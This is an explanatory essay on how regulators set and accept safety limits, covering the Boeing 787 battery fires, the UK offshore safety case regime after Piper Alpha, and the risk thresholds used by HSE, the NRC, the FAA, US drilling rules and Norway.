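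After a series of fires and failures in nickel-cadmium batteries, mostly on small aircraft, the FAA added general rules for them in 1977 and 1978. Rechargeable lithium batteries, however, still needed special conditions in March 2026, apart from very small ones that the aircraft does not need for safety. The delay had some benefit, because a general rule written in 2007 would have fixed in place an understanding of these batteries that soon proved wrong.

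### The Boeing 787's batteries

In September 2004 Boeing told the FAA that it intended to use lithium-ion batteries on the 787. Each aircraft would have two eight-cell batteries of the same model, one to supply selected electrical equipment and the other to start the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. The FAA decided that its battery rules did not cover the new technology. In an issue paper of March 2006 it noted that lithium-ion batteries were much more prone than older types to thermal runaway, a self-sustaining rise in a cell's temperature and pressure.

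Nine special conditions followed in 2007. The second required the design to "preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". Others dealt with explosion, toxic gas, leaking fluid, overcharging, low charge and maintenance. The Air Line Pilots Association, the only body to comment, asked the FAA to make sure that gases could not enter the cabin and that the crew had a way to put out a battery fire. The FAA left the conditions unchanged, answering that they already limited gases to less than hazardous quantities and were meant to prevent fires.

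Boeing hired Thales, a French company, to design the system that included the batteries, and Thales hired GS Yuasa of Japan to make them. In its safety assessment, Boeing classed a battery venting smoke and fire as catastrophic, so the FAA's one-in-a-billion target applied. It classed venting without fire as hazardous, with a ceiling of one in 10 million per flight hour. Boeing concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire and designed protection against that. It believed that a short circuit inside a cell would make that cell vent smoke but would not spread to the others.

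Boeing also estimated that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours, the same rate as its ceiling. It based the estimate on about 14,000 industrial cells of similar design made by GS Yuasa, none of which had failed. As a rule of thumb, after H hours without a failure one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/H. But this applies to the new cells only if they behave in their new use as the old ones did.

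On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston after the passengers and crew had left. A mechanic found the auxiliary battery on fire and could not put it out with an extinguisher, and one firefighter received minor injuries. The aircraft had flown 169 hours. Nine days later the main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 over Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing at Takamatsu. The FAA grounded US-registered 787s the same day, and other countries did the same. The whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours.

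The Poisson formula gives the chance of a certain number of events when they occur independently at a steady average rate. If λ is the expected number, the chance of exactly k events is:

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

At one event per 10 million hours, the expected number of events in 52,000 hours is 0.0052. The chance of no events is e^(−0.0052), or 0.9948135, and the chance of exactly one is 0.0052 times that, or 0.0051730. The chance of two or more is therefore 0.0000135, about 1 in 74,000. If Boeing's rate applied to each battery, the expected number would double, because every aircraft has two, and the chance of two or more events would rise to about 1 in 19,000.

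Two events are too few to measure a rate precisely. The observed rate was one in 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the estimate, but chance could account for part of that. Even if the true rate had been one in 146,000 hours, almost 70 times the estimate, the chance of two or more events so early would have been only about one in twenty. Bad luck among the many estimates in an airliner's safety assessment is also an unlikely explanation. If a thousand estimates like this one were all correct, the chance that any of them would appear to fail so badly would still be little more than 1 per cent. The formula assumes that failures are independent, and these two may have had a common cause, but that would also be a reason to distrust the estimate.

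The NTSB accepted that GS Yuasa's statistical method followed industry practice, but objected that nobody had documented how the industrial cells' working conditions compared with those on an aircraft, where, for example, the air pressure keeps changing. Greater stress could speed up known failures or cause new ones.

There was even less evidence for the assumption that a failure would stay in one cell. In November 2006 GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through a cell in a fully charged battery to cause a short circuit. The neighbouring cells grew warmer but did not vent. This was a single trial on a pre-production battery, without the electrical grounding it would have on the aircraft. It was run at 10 to 15 degrees Celsius, which is typical of the equipment bay in flight, but the battery's maximum was 70. After the fires, the NTSB and a testing laboratory repeated the experiment at 70 degrees,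 and thermal runaway spread to every cell. Japanese investigators ran three tests, two of them with a grounded battery, and runaway spread in both of those.

Boeing's assessment neither stated nor justified the assumption. The draft FAA guidance that Boeing was using called for both, and for extra caution where the data could not fully justify the analysis. Several reviewers missed the omission, including FAA engineers and Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf. The NTSB thought this was partly because no document linked each special condition to the assumptions and tests behind it. Minutes of the monthly meetings between Boeing and the FAA show no discussion of the matter.

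Read literally, the condition ruled out thermal runaway even in a single cell and, unlike some of the others, made no exception for rare failures. In its assessment, Boeing allowed that one cell might vent, and the FAA accepted the assessment. Comparing the condition with the test plan would have shown that no certification test put a cell into runaway.

Boeing had also set the battery's maximum operating temperature at 70 degrees, the figure for nickel-cadmium batteries on its other aircraft. NTSB found that the lithium-ion cells began to heat themselves at 62 degrees and called the limit inappropriate. France's accident investigation bureau said self-heating began at 85 degrees, because the heating measured near 62 was too slight for the equipment to detect reliably. It also wanted the report to state that nobody had found out why the first cell short-circuited. NTSB acknowledged this in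 its analysis but left it out of its statement of probable cause, where it blamed Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of a short circuit and the FAA for not noticing the omission.

In April 2013 the FAA let the 787 fly again on condition that airlines installed a modified battery with better insulation between the cells, inside a sealed steel enclosure with a duct to carry gas out of the aircraft. The special conditions of 2007 had not required an enclosure of that kind. In March 2014 a joint FAA and Boeing team reported that the 787 was "soundly designed" and "met its intended safety level". As a judgement on the original battery, that is hard to reconcile with two failures in 52,000 hours.

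## Acceptance of a safety case: the UK offshore regime

British offshore law requires an operator to write a safety case for a whole installation, a document that links safety requirements to the evidence that the installation meets them. No document did this for the FAA's conditions on Boeing's batteries.

### From Piper Alpha to the present regulations

The requirement grew out of the fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, in July 1988. Pape (1992), who was head of safety analysis in HSE's Offshore Safety Division, summarised the public inquiry's findings in *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases*. Hydrocarbon liquid probably leaked from a temporary flange that had been put under high pressure by mistake. The vapour exploded and damaged the platform's safety systems. Fires then spread until they burst high-pressure gas pipelines, which at first fed the flames with several hundred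 kilograms of gas a second. Most of the 167 dead, who included two rescuers, suffocated in the accommodation block. Pape thought many might have lived if they had known how long the block would protect them and if there had been a protected way out.

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, reported in November 1990 and made 106 recommendations, about a third of them on evacuation, escape and rescue. He recommended moving to goal-setting rules and requiring a safety case for each installation. HSE took over offshore safety in April 1991. According to Barrell (1992), ministers and the commission that oversaw HSE gave top priority to preparing for the new regime.

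The first safety case regulations followed in 1992. A second set, in force from April 2006, no longer required quantified risk assessment (QRA), the calculation of accident frequencies and consequences. Operators also had to demonstrate in the safety case that they would comply with health and safety law, and no longer had to demonstrate there that major accident risks were as low as reasonably practicable. In its *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)* (2006), HSE said this did not lower the standard because the general law already contained the same duty.

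The current rules, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, implement a European directive that followed the 2010 explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Because the rules also cover environmental damage, HSE shares most decisions with the government's offshore environmental regulator, and they work together as the Offshore Major Accident Regulator. The 2005 regulations still apply in estuaries and other internal waters. The version of the 2015 regulations in force since April 2026 also covers installations that store carbon dioxide or produce hydrogen, for which HSE decides alone.

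### What the regulator accepts

Under regulation 17, the operator of a production platform must send the regulator a safety case at least six months before operations begin, and must not operate the platform until the regulator accepts it. Owners of drilling rigs and other installations that do not produce oil or gas must do so at least three months before. A court can imprison offenders for up to two years.

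An inspector who wants to shut down an ordinary workplace has to find something wrong with it. Offshore, the burden is on the operator, because running a platform without an accepted safety case is illegal even if nobody has found a fault. After accepting a safety case, the regulator can still order the operator to revise it, and can suspend it if the revision is not good enough. It can also halt operations by notifying the operator that, in its opinion, the proposed safeguards fall short of the law.

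The 2015 regulations do not define acceptance, but the draft of the 1992 regulations did. Under that draft, as Pape reported, HSE would accept a safety case by notifying the sender that it was "satisfied with the case for health and safety made out in it". Pape pointed out that HSE had to be satisfied with the case itself, and that acceptance did not reduce the operator's responsibility for the installation. HSE wrote more bluntly in its guidance for inspectors on the 2005 rules, *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, that acceptance "does not mean that the installation is safe".

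The guidance sets three tests. The document must contain all the facts that the regulations require. It must not reveal any breach of safety law that is more than trivial, unless the operator includes a plan for putting the breach right. An accepted platform may therefore have known shortcomings. Finally, the operator's demonstrations must not be deficient, and HSE gives four reasons for finding that they are:

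- the management system is unlikely to ensure compliance with the law
- the audit arrangements are unlikely to achieve their purpose
- the hazard identification or risk assessment is too weak to support decisions about risk
- the operator could reasonably do more to reduce the risk

To refuse a safety case for the last reason, an assessor must judge the installation as well as the document. An assessor who can name a worthwhile safeguard that the operator has left out has grounds to refuse, however well the operator argues.

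HSE limits how closely assessors should examine a safety case, however. It reads "demonstrate" as "show" rather than "prove", so information that is convincing on its face should normally be enough, and assessors should rely on professional judgement rather than extensive scrutiny. They decide from the document and the operator's answers to their questions, and nobody checks at this stage that the platform matches its description. For that reason HSE regards a deliberately misleading safety case as a serious offence. In 1992 Pape had expected HSE to look into supporting references and perhaps visit platforms during an assessment. Inspectors still go offshore and independent verifiers examine critical equipment, but these checks are separate from acceptance.

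### What a safety case contains

The regulations define a major accident broadly. The term covers fires, explosions and losses of well control that could kill or seriously injure someone, and any other event at work that kills or seriously injures five or more people. The safety case for a production platform must include:

- every hazard that could cause a major accident, with its likelihood, its consequences and the measures that control it
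- the management system, including the control of contractors and the arrangements for audit
- the structure, plant and layout of the platform, its wells and pipelines, and the conditions at its location
- the work that people will do there and the maximum number on board
- the main requirements of the design specification, including any limits for safe operation
- the equipment for controlling wells and preventing fires and explosions
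- the arrangements for refuge, evacuation and emergency response
- the scheme for independent examination of critical equipment
- a summary of how workers took part in preparing the safety case

The limits are part of a much longer description, whereas an American reactor licence sets them out separately. The owner of a drilling rig must also give the weather and sea conditions beyond which the rig cannot safely stay in place or operate. Once the regulator has accepted the safety case, the operator commits an offence if it does not follow the procedures and arrangements in it. The operator has a defence if following them would have been worse for safety and there was no time to revise the document. HSE advises operators to set realistic limits because it will not normally exempt them from their own safety cases.

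HSE wants a safety case to be self-contained and to give the main arguments succinctly, with enough detail to make them convincing. Operators have complained that safety cases keep getting longer and harder to use.

### From submission to decision

The operator of a new production platform sends the regulator a notification of the design long before it writes the safety case, early enough to take account of any comments the regulator makes within three months. HSE tells its inspectors that an operator can take account of a comment without agreeing to act on it. But an operator that ignores a comment may have to defend the same choice again when it submits the safety case, when changing the design will cost far more.

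The Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *Framework Diagram* for assessing safety cases gives a timetable, counted from the day of submission.

| Stage | New production platform | Drilling rig or other non-production installation |
|---|---|---|
| Initial review; the regulator may return a weak case | Days 2–15 | Days 2–15 |
| Specialists agree what each of them will assess | Days 16–30 | Days 16–30 |
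| Specialists raise their issues | By day 85 | By day 40 |
| Operator answers | By day 104 | By day 59 |
| Specialists finish their reports | By day 170 | By day 80 |
| Assessment manager makes a recommendation | Days 171–175 | Days 81–85 |
| Regulator decides | Days 176–180 | Days 86–90 |

The regulator can take more time only if the operator agrees. Specialists assess only what their instructions cover, and they need not reassess information that the regulator has already accepted. This saves effort, but an error missed in the first assessment may also go unnoticed in later ones.

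HSE's specialists assess safety cases against a set of principles, of which there were 36 in the 2006 edition. An operator should search systematically for hazards, allow for uncertainty, and avoid splitting a substantial risk into parts that each look trivial. If it uses a risk calculation to justify leaving out a safeguard that good practice or engineering judgement would favour, it must give HSE a detailed explanation. If it rejects a safeguard as not reasonably practicable, it must compare the cost with the benefit. In 2006, HSE considered about £6 million per life saved to be the lowest figure an offshore operator should use in that comparison.

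Specialists ask two kinds of question. A clarification is a routine request to explain a passage. An assessment issue is more serious, as the Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *Competent Authority Portal ('CAP') Industry User Guidance for Safety Cases* (2025) explains. Specialists raise one when information is missing, inadequate or wrong and there may be a gap in the safeguards against a major accident. The operator must answer each issue separately, and the inspector can send back a poor answer. The regulator may refuse to accept the case until the operator has resolved the issue. After acceptance, the operator submits a final copy with any changes it promised during the assessment.

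Specialists sometimes disagree. One may find the case unacceptable while all the others would accept it, which the regulator calls a finely balanced decision. Under a separate *Framework Diagram*, the people involved write down their views and meet. If they still disagree, the manager of the case tries to settle the matter, and then a panel not involved in the assessment reviews the evidence and a senior manager decides. Only managers who permanently hold certain senior posts may accept a safety case, according to HSE's *Delegated Authority*. An operator can appeal to the Secretary of State against a refusal, but the refusal stands during the appeal.

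### The temporary refuge

Most of the men who died on Piper Alpha were in a building that nobody had shown to be a safe place to wait. Lord Cullen therefore recommended that every installation have a temporary refuge, where people can gather, find out what is happening, and decide whether to fight the fire, wait or leave. The refuge is usually all or part of the accommodation block. The operator must show how long it will protect the crew and how often it is likely to fail.

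The time is the total people need to reach the refuge, perhaps while helping injured colleagues, assess the emergency, decide what to do, prepare to leave and get to the lifeboats. In 1992 HSE judged that this would usually take at least an hour. Operators that proposed less would need a very stringent justification, and those that proposed an hour would still have to show that it was enough for their installation.

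Smoke is one of the things that can shorten this time. In a simple model, the refuge exchanges a fraction n of its air with the outside every hour and the smoke outside stays constant. After t hours the concentration inside, as a fraction of the concentration outside, is:

1 − e^(−nt)

If people can no longer function once the concentration inside reaches 20 per cent of that outside, a refuge that exchanges 35 per cent of its air each hour (n = 0.35) gives them about 38 minutes. To give them an hour, the operator must cut n to about 0.22. It can then adopt that leakage rate as a performance standard and test the building against it, which turns a requirement about survival into a limit that a technician can measure. HSE has published fuller models for smoke and gas and for heat, which matter because people in the refuge must remain able to make rational decisions.

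For reliability, the operator estimates how often each serious accident will happen, multiplies that by the estimated chance that the refuge will then fail too soon, and adds up the results. The following figures are invented.

| Accident | Expected frequency | Chance that the refuge fails within the hour | Refuge failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas fire beneath the refuge | Once in 2,000 years | 50% | 0.00025 |
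| Smaller fire, with an air intake that may fail to close | Once in 100 years | 2% | 0.00020 |
| Blowout from a well | Once in 1,000 years | 30% | 0.00030 |
| Total | | | 0.00075 |

This refuge would fail about once in 1,300 years. HSE's benchmark is about one failure in 1,000 years, so the operator would meet it, but would still have to consider whether it could reasonably do better. If smaller fires happened once in 40 years, the total would be 0.00105 failures a year and the refuge would miss the benchmark. Operators without their own records may have to use industry averages, and Pape warned that a particular platform might perform differently. He wanted operators to state their assumptions and to err on the side of pessimism.

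The benchmark dates from HSE's preparations for the first regulations. Cullen had recommended that operators use quantified risk assessment to show that the refuge met acceptance standards, but those standards did not yet exist. Pape wrote that HSE had to suggest some, and that the risk of refuge failure should be as low as reasonably practicable, which would generally mean less than one in 1,000 a year. He called the figures initial benchmarks and expected companies to set their own criteria later.

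In one sense companies now do, because the 2006 principles require the operator to have criteria for the refuge and to show that it meets them, without giving a number. But HSE's guidance to inspectors, *Temporary Refuge Impairment Frequency (TRIF) for Normally Unattended Installations (NUI)*, gives one in 1,000 a year, originally a provisional starting point, as the generally accepted "intolerability threshold". Offshore companies have also typically used one in 1,000 a year as the highest tolerable risk of death for an individual worker, but that is a separate criterion, since a refuge can fail when a particular worker is ashore.

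HSE wrote this guidance because some operators and their consultants had confused the two. On platforms that people visit only occasionally, they multiplied the frequency of refuge failure by the fraction of the year when anyone was on board. Suppose a refuge would fail twice in 1,000 years and people are present for a tenth of the time. The calculation gives 0.0002 a year, a fifth of the threshold, although the refuge is twice as likely to fail as the threshold allows. The estimate of individual risk already allows for time spent on board, and making the same allowance here can hide a weak refuge, although the method has some logic because a failure kills nobody when the refuge is empty. HSE told inspectors to ask for the unadjusted figure and, where it was near or above the threshold, for a review of the calculation and the refuge itself. The operator may replace a cautious assumption with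 a more realistic one, but only if it explains and justifies the change.

### How often regulators refuse

*U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1994) reported that, for Britain's first round of assessments, HSE and the industry had agreed on 61 priority cases, at least one from each North Sea operator, so that comments on these could help operators with the rest. By 1995 HSE had assessed around 250 cases in two years, according to Brighton, Fearnley and Brearley (1995), who worked on them. Their paper focuses on the parts of explosion analysis that made acceptance most difficult. Even if an operator predicted the pressure of an explosion well, it might still have to justify its safeguards with much more analysis of how often explosions would happen and how much damage they would do.

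There seems to be no readily available count of how many cases HSE refused, in that round or since. Such a count would miss many failures, because the regulator can return a case after the initial review and an operator can withdraw one, normally after talking to the inspector. Assessors also get many weak cases corrected before the decision is due.

Australia has a similar regime and publishes more about it. Its regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA), refused 23 of the 102 safety cases submitted in 2015, according to Energy News Bulletin's *Offshore injury rates rise*. NOPSEMA's *Annual Data Tables* (2025) list 98 submissions for that year, 28 new cases and 70 revisions. With either total, the refusal rate is between 22 and 24 per cent. This is approximate because some of the refusals may concern cases submitted in 2014.

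One year's refusal rate is weak evidence of the long-term rate. NOPSEMA's *Annual Data Tables* (2026) lists 890 safety cases submitted by operators between 2016 and 2025, of which 752 were revisions. The chart of refusals in NOPSEMA's *Annual Charts 2025* (2026) groups safety cases with diving and pipeline plans, so it does not give a separate rate for safety cases. The 2015 figure does show that acceptance there was not a formality, but it doesn't mean that nearly a quarter of the installations were dangerous, since a regulator may refuse a poor argument for a safe platform.

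### Does acceptance avoid a judgement on the limit?

Supporters of acceptance argue that approval would weaken the operator's sense of responsibility, whereas a company that has to defend its own limit must keep asking whether it could do better. The 2015 regulations make operators primarily responsible for controlling major accident risks and require them to keep improving that control. Supporters also argue that a single approved limit would not suit both new and old platforms, because some protection that can be designed into a new platform would be extremely expensive to add to an old one. Finally, they argue that a regulator that approved a limit after only a few months with a safety case would imply that it knew more than it did.

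The opposing argument is that acceptance lets a dangerous operation begin, and the people on board will reasonably take it as a sign that someone independent thinks the platform is safe enough, when the regulator has said only that it is satisfied with a document. The regulator has not checked that the document is true, and it asks the operator to show its conclusions rather than prove them. If the limit turns out to be wrong, the regulator can say that it did not set the limit. The refuge threshold makes this arrangement harder to defend, because inspectors apply a figure that appears nowhere in the regulations. Operators therefore have good reason to aim for that figure, but the regulator has never had to justify it as a rule.

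The law still requires some judgement from the regulator, because an assessor has to decide whether the operator could reasonably do more. The history of the refuge benchmark also counts against the supporters' prediction about responsibility. HSE expected companies to develop their own criteria, but they largely kept the number HSE had suggested.

The regulator could answer much of the criticism by publishing its reasons for accepting an operator's main limits. The 2015 regulations require it to give reasons when it orders a revision or suspends a safety case, but regulation 17 does not require reasons for an acceptance. The NRC, by contrast, writes a safety evaluation when it approves a change to a reactor's limits. British specialists already write reports and a recommendation for the manager who decides. If the regulator published the parts that cover the main limits, workers could see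 why it found them good enough, and the operator would still be responsible for defending them.

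## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Setting a safety limit involves two decisions, which different organisations can make. One is how much risk is acceptable, and the other is what limit on the plant, such as a pressure, speed or leakage rate, will keep risk to that level. An offshore operator in Britain chooses how airtight to make its temporary refuge, but inspectors compare the result with a failure rate of once in 1,000 years, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) chose.

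A safety limit can depend on a choice of acceptable risk without stating it, so the choice is easy to overlook. Someone who reads the pressure limit in an American reactor's specifications cannot tell how likely the vessel is to burst at that pressure, or who decided that the likelihood was low enough.

### Figures that the regulator sets

Britain's figures grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that HSE publish guidance on how much risk was tolerable. HSE did so in 1988, revised the guidance in 1992 and extended the approach to other industries in 2001.

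HSE held that no large group of workers should normally face more than a one in 1,000 chance of death a year, about the risk in the most dangerous ordinary jobs. For people living near a plant, who had not chosen the risk and earned nothing from it, HSE set the limit at one in 10,000 a year, close to the average person's chance of dying on Britain's roads at the time. It regarded a risk below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the British nuclear regulator also uses the one in 10,000 and one in a million figures for the public.

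Most industrial risks fall between the upper and lower lines, where the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. A plant that exposes its neighbours to a risk of one in 50,000 a year is well below the upper line, but its operator still breaks the law if it leaves out a cheap and effective precaution.

The NRC began work on its safety goals after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted in 1979. It consulted the public, tried out a version from 1983 and adopted a final policy in 1986. Under the policy, an average person living near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident of no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. For the population around the plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes. The NRC put an American's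 risk of accidental death at about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the first goal is a risk of no more than about 5 in 10 million a year.

To calculate the risk to a neighbour, an analyst has to model the reactor accident, the containment, the weather and the evacuation. NRC staff therefore rely mainly on two benchmarks for earlier stages of an accident. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and a large early release of radioactivity less than once in 100,000. If such a release gave the average person living within a mile a 3 per cent chance of a prompt death, a plant at the release benchmark would expose that person to a risk of 0.00001 × 0.03, or 3 in 10 million a year, which is inside the health goal. The benchmark can stand in for the goal only if the 3 per cent figure is about right.

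*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* treats this American practice as an exception. In most industries, companies compare a risk estimate directly with a threshold before making a major decision, whereas the NRC uses its figures to work out which safety measures are adequate.

The NRC has also been reluctant to turn the figures into law. One draft of Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules for all kinds of reactor, contained a paragraph that would have made cumulative risk numbers from the health goals binding. Edits to the draft published by the NRC deleted it, with the comment that it would be "inappropriately codifying" the numbers.

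The FAA's one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic failures came from the accident record. Serious accidents with operational or airframe causes had happened about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of them. Aviation authorities reasoned that systems on new aircraft should do no worse, which meant causing no more than one serious accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible system failures that could destroy it, and divided the allowed risk equally among them, which gave one in a billion hours for each. European certification guidance, which sets out this reasoning, describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary.

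All of these figures are guidance or policy, but a failure to meet them has different consequences.

| Figure | Legal status | What follows if an estimate is worse |
|---|---|---|
| UK: 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, 1 in 10,000 for the public | Guidance under a general legal duty | The regulator would not normally allow the activity, whatever its benefits |
| UK: 1 in a million a year | Guidance under the same duty | The operator has to show that it has done all that is reasonably practicable |
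| NRC health goals | Policy statement | Nothing automatic; the NRC uses the goals to judge its rules as a whole |
| NRC core damage and release benchmarks | Staff guidance | Staff become much less willing to accept changes that add risk |
| FAA: 1 in a billion flight hours | Guidance on the words "extremely improbable" in Part 25 | The applicant has to improve the design or justify it in another way |

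Putting risk figures in guidance rather than in binding rules lets a regulator accept a good plant whose calculated risk is slightly too high, and it avoids lawsuits over estimates that may be wrong by a factor of ten. But no legislature has voted on these figures, and operators have reason to treat them almost as rules, as with the refuge benchmark.

### From a risk target to a design requirement

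An invented example shows how a manufacturer turns the FAA's target into a task for mechanics. Suppose an aircraft has a main pump and a backup, and that losing both would be catastrophic. The main pump fails once in 100,000 flight hours and the backup once in a million. The crew would notice a main pump failure immediately, but a backup failure stays hidden until mechanics test the backup, which they do every T hours.

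When the main pump fails, the backup will on average have gone T/2 hours since its last test. The chance that it has already failed is therefore about 0.000001 × T/2. Leaving aside the small chance that the backup fails later in the same flight, the rate at which the aircraft loses both pumps is:

0.00001 × 0.000001 × T/2 per flight hour

For this to be no more than one in a billion, the time between tests of the backup, T, must be no more than 200 hours. A busy long-haul airliner flies that much in about two weeks. If airlines would not accept such frequent tests, the manufacturer could buy a backup that fails a tenth as often, which would extend the interval to 2,000 hours, or fit a sensor that warns the crew as soon as the backup fails. Each option turns the target into a specific maintenance or design requirement.

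The calculation treats the two failures as independent. If one main pump failure in a hundred also disabled the backup, perhaps because both pumps used the same contaminated fluid, the aircraft would lose both once in 10 million hours. That is 100 times the target rate, and testing the backup more often would not help. The FAA chose the target, but the manufacturer supplies the failure rates and the argument that the pumps fail independently. Boeing's estimates for the 787's batteries met the FAA's targets on paper.

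### A default that the operator can argue against

American offshore drilling rules contain a default figure that an operator may replace if it can justify another. Drillers fill a well with a dense fluid, called mud, whose weight keeps oil and gas in the rock. The mud has to be heavy enough to keep gas out of the well, but not so heavy that it cracks the rock and drains away, because then too little may be left to hold the gas back.

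In 2016, six years after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people, the federal offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, set a numerical limit at the upper end of this range, requiring planned drilling mud to be at least 0.5 pounds per gallon lighter than mud that would crack the weakest exposed rock. Engineers convert mud weight to pressure by multiplying it by the depth in feet and by 0.052, so the margin at 10,000 feet is 260 pounds per square inch.

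Suppose gas would enter a well if the mud weighed less than 12.6 pounds per gallon, and the rock would crack at 13.5. Under the rule, the mud may weigh anything from just over 12.6 to 13.0. If the rock would crack at 13.0 instead, the limit is 12.5, which is too light to keep the gas out. The operator must then redesign the well, for instance by cementing in another length of steel casing, or ask for a smaller margin.

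Under the 2016 rule, an operator could propose a different mud weight in its application for a drilling permit if it supported the proposal with, for example, risk modelling or data from nearby wells. Companies had argued that a fixed margin would rule out some deepwater wells, where the range of safe mud weights is often narrow. The 2019 revision relaxed other parts of the rule but kept the half-pound default and still let operators justify an alternative. The 2023 revision dealt mainly with blowout preventers, the large valves that can seal a well in an emergency, and also left the default in place.

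A default puts the burden of proof on the operator without forcing every well into the same design. But it doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable, because the rule attaches no probability of a blowout to the half-pound margin. An engineer who proposes 0.3 instead has to persuade the regulator that it is safe enough, and neither has a stated level of safety to compare it with. The regulator can only judge the proposal by its own experience and what it has allowed elsewhere.

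### Criteria that the operator sets

Norway leaves more of the decision about risk to the company. Since the early 1990s its petroleum rules have required operators to set their own risk acceptance criteria. Under the present rules, these must cover people on the installation (including groups that face particular risk), harm to third parties, acute pollution, and the loss of main safety functions such as escape routes and the strength of the main structure. Each operator compares its estimated risks with figures that its own managers have chosen.

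Two Norwegian risk researchers, Terje Aven and Jan Erik Vinnem, argue that under this arrangement companies tend to choose criteria they will meet, and engineers then concentrate on showing that the estimate passes instead of looking for a safer design. Suppose a company knows its platforms usually come out at about eight expected deaths per 100 million working hours, and sets its criterion at ten. A new design estimated at eight will pass, and nobody has much reason to ask whether a different layout would have brought it down to five. Aven and Vinnem proposed managing risk without such criteria, by comparing alternatives and adopting improvements unless their cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

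Uncertainty in the estimates strengthens their case. Two competent analysts' estimates for the same platform can easily differ by a factor of two or more, so the difference between nine and eleven means little, even though the company's decision may depend on it.

The usual defence of setting risk criteria in advance is that a company does better to commit itself before it sees what a particular improvement would cost. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* similarly argues that predefined thresholds can prevent motivated reasoning about what is acceptable and make AI developers act on their risk estimates, but concedes that thresholds may also create an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. In Norway, where companies choose their own criteria, a company can pass either by lowering its estimate or by choosing a looser criterion, so the defence is weaker there than where someone else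 sets the threshold.

A better defence is that Norwegian rules, like Britain's, require operators to reduce risk further where they reasonably can, even after meeting their own criteria.

Norway's regulator kept the requirement but also sets its own minimum standard, under which an accidental load likely to occur at least once in 10,000 years must not cause the loss of a main safety function. Since 2015 its guidelines have described risk as the consequences of an activity together with the uncertainty about them, which is close to Aven's definition. Operators therefore have to explain what they do not know as well as report a number. This addresses mechanical use of the criteria more than the temptation to choose easy ones. The minimum standard is more useful against that temptation, because companies cannot adjust it.

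### The NRC's proposal of July 2026

On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed a rule that would let reactor applicants suggest more of the criteria for judging their designs. The rule responds to the presidential order of May 2025 on nuclear licensing and, according to Power Magazine, combines 17 separate measures. (In September the NRC announced another proposal, described by Hale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, which covers earthquake design and the way the agency imposes new requirements on existing plants.)

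A proposed section of the regulations, 10 CFR 50.220, would let applicants and licensees replace prescriptive acceptance criteria with their own risk-informed or performance-based ones. A performance-based criterion sets a required result, such as a maximum fuel temperature, without prescribing how to achieve it. Applicants now need an exemption to depart from the General Design Criteria, the basic principles for American reactor design, and often need one to depart from a prescriptive limit. Under the proposal, they could justify these departures in their applications instead.

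One example is the NRC's changes to its criterion on reactivity, which concerns how fast the nuclear reaction can speed up. Applicants would no longer have to analyse the sudden ejection or drop of a control rod, the kind of accident behind the dispute over fuel limits at Browns Ferry. They could propose a different accident to test the reactor's control systems. That makes sense for a reactor without control rods of that kind, but it also lets the applicant help choose the accident that its own design must survive.

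The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert group that reviews safety questions for the NRC, described the accompanying draft guidance in its letter of 24 July, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). Under this guidance, applicants would state which conditions their criteria cover, give the values or performance targets, and consider the combined effect of all the alternatives they propose. They would also have to maintain adequate defence in depth (several independent layers of protection) and sufficient safety margins.

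This still differs from the Norwegian arrangement, because the NRC would review an applicant's criteria before accepting them. But "adequate" and "sufficient" are not numerical limits, so much would depend on the reviewers' judgment. Once they accept a criterion for one design, other applicants will probably cite it.

#### Which accidents an applicant must analyse

The same rule covers which accidents reactor designers must consider. Designers of large water-cooled reactors have traditionally worked from a list in the NRC's review guidance. The list fits newer designs less well, especially those that use a different coolant. The presidential order told the NRC to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" so that safety assessments focus on credible, realistic risks.

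The rule would define only two categories of event. The numbers are in draft guidance, so an applicant could justify another approach without an exemption. The numbers apply to the initiating event, the first thing to go wrong, such as a broken pipe.

| Frequency of the initiating event, per reactor-year | Category | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 or more | Design basis event | Traditional conservative methods, to show that safety-related equipment can cope |
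| From 1 in a million up to 1 in 10,000 | Beyond design basis event | Realistic assumptions, with credit for ordinary equipment that the event has not disabled |
| Less than 1 in a million | Not credible | None, unless another regulation requires it |

For an event in the middle category, the applicant would also have to show that the plant has adequate defence in depth and no cliff edge, a point at which a slightly worse event would have much worse results. Some rare accidents, such as a total loss of alternating-current power, would stay in the analysis whatever their estimated frequency, because separate regulations cover them.

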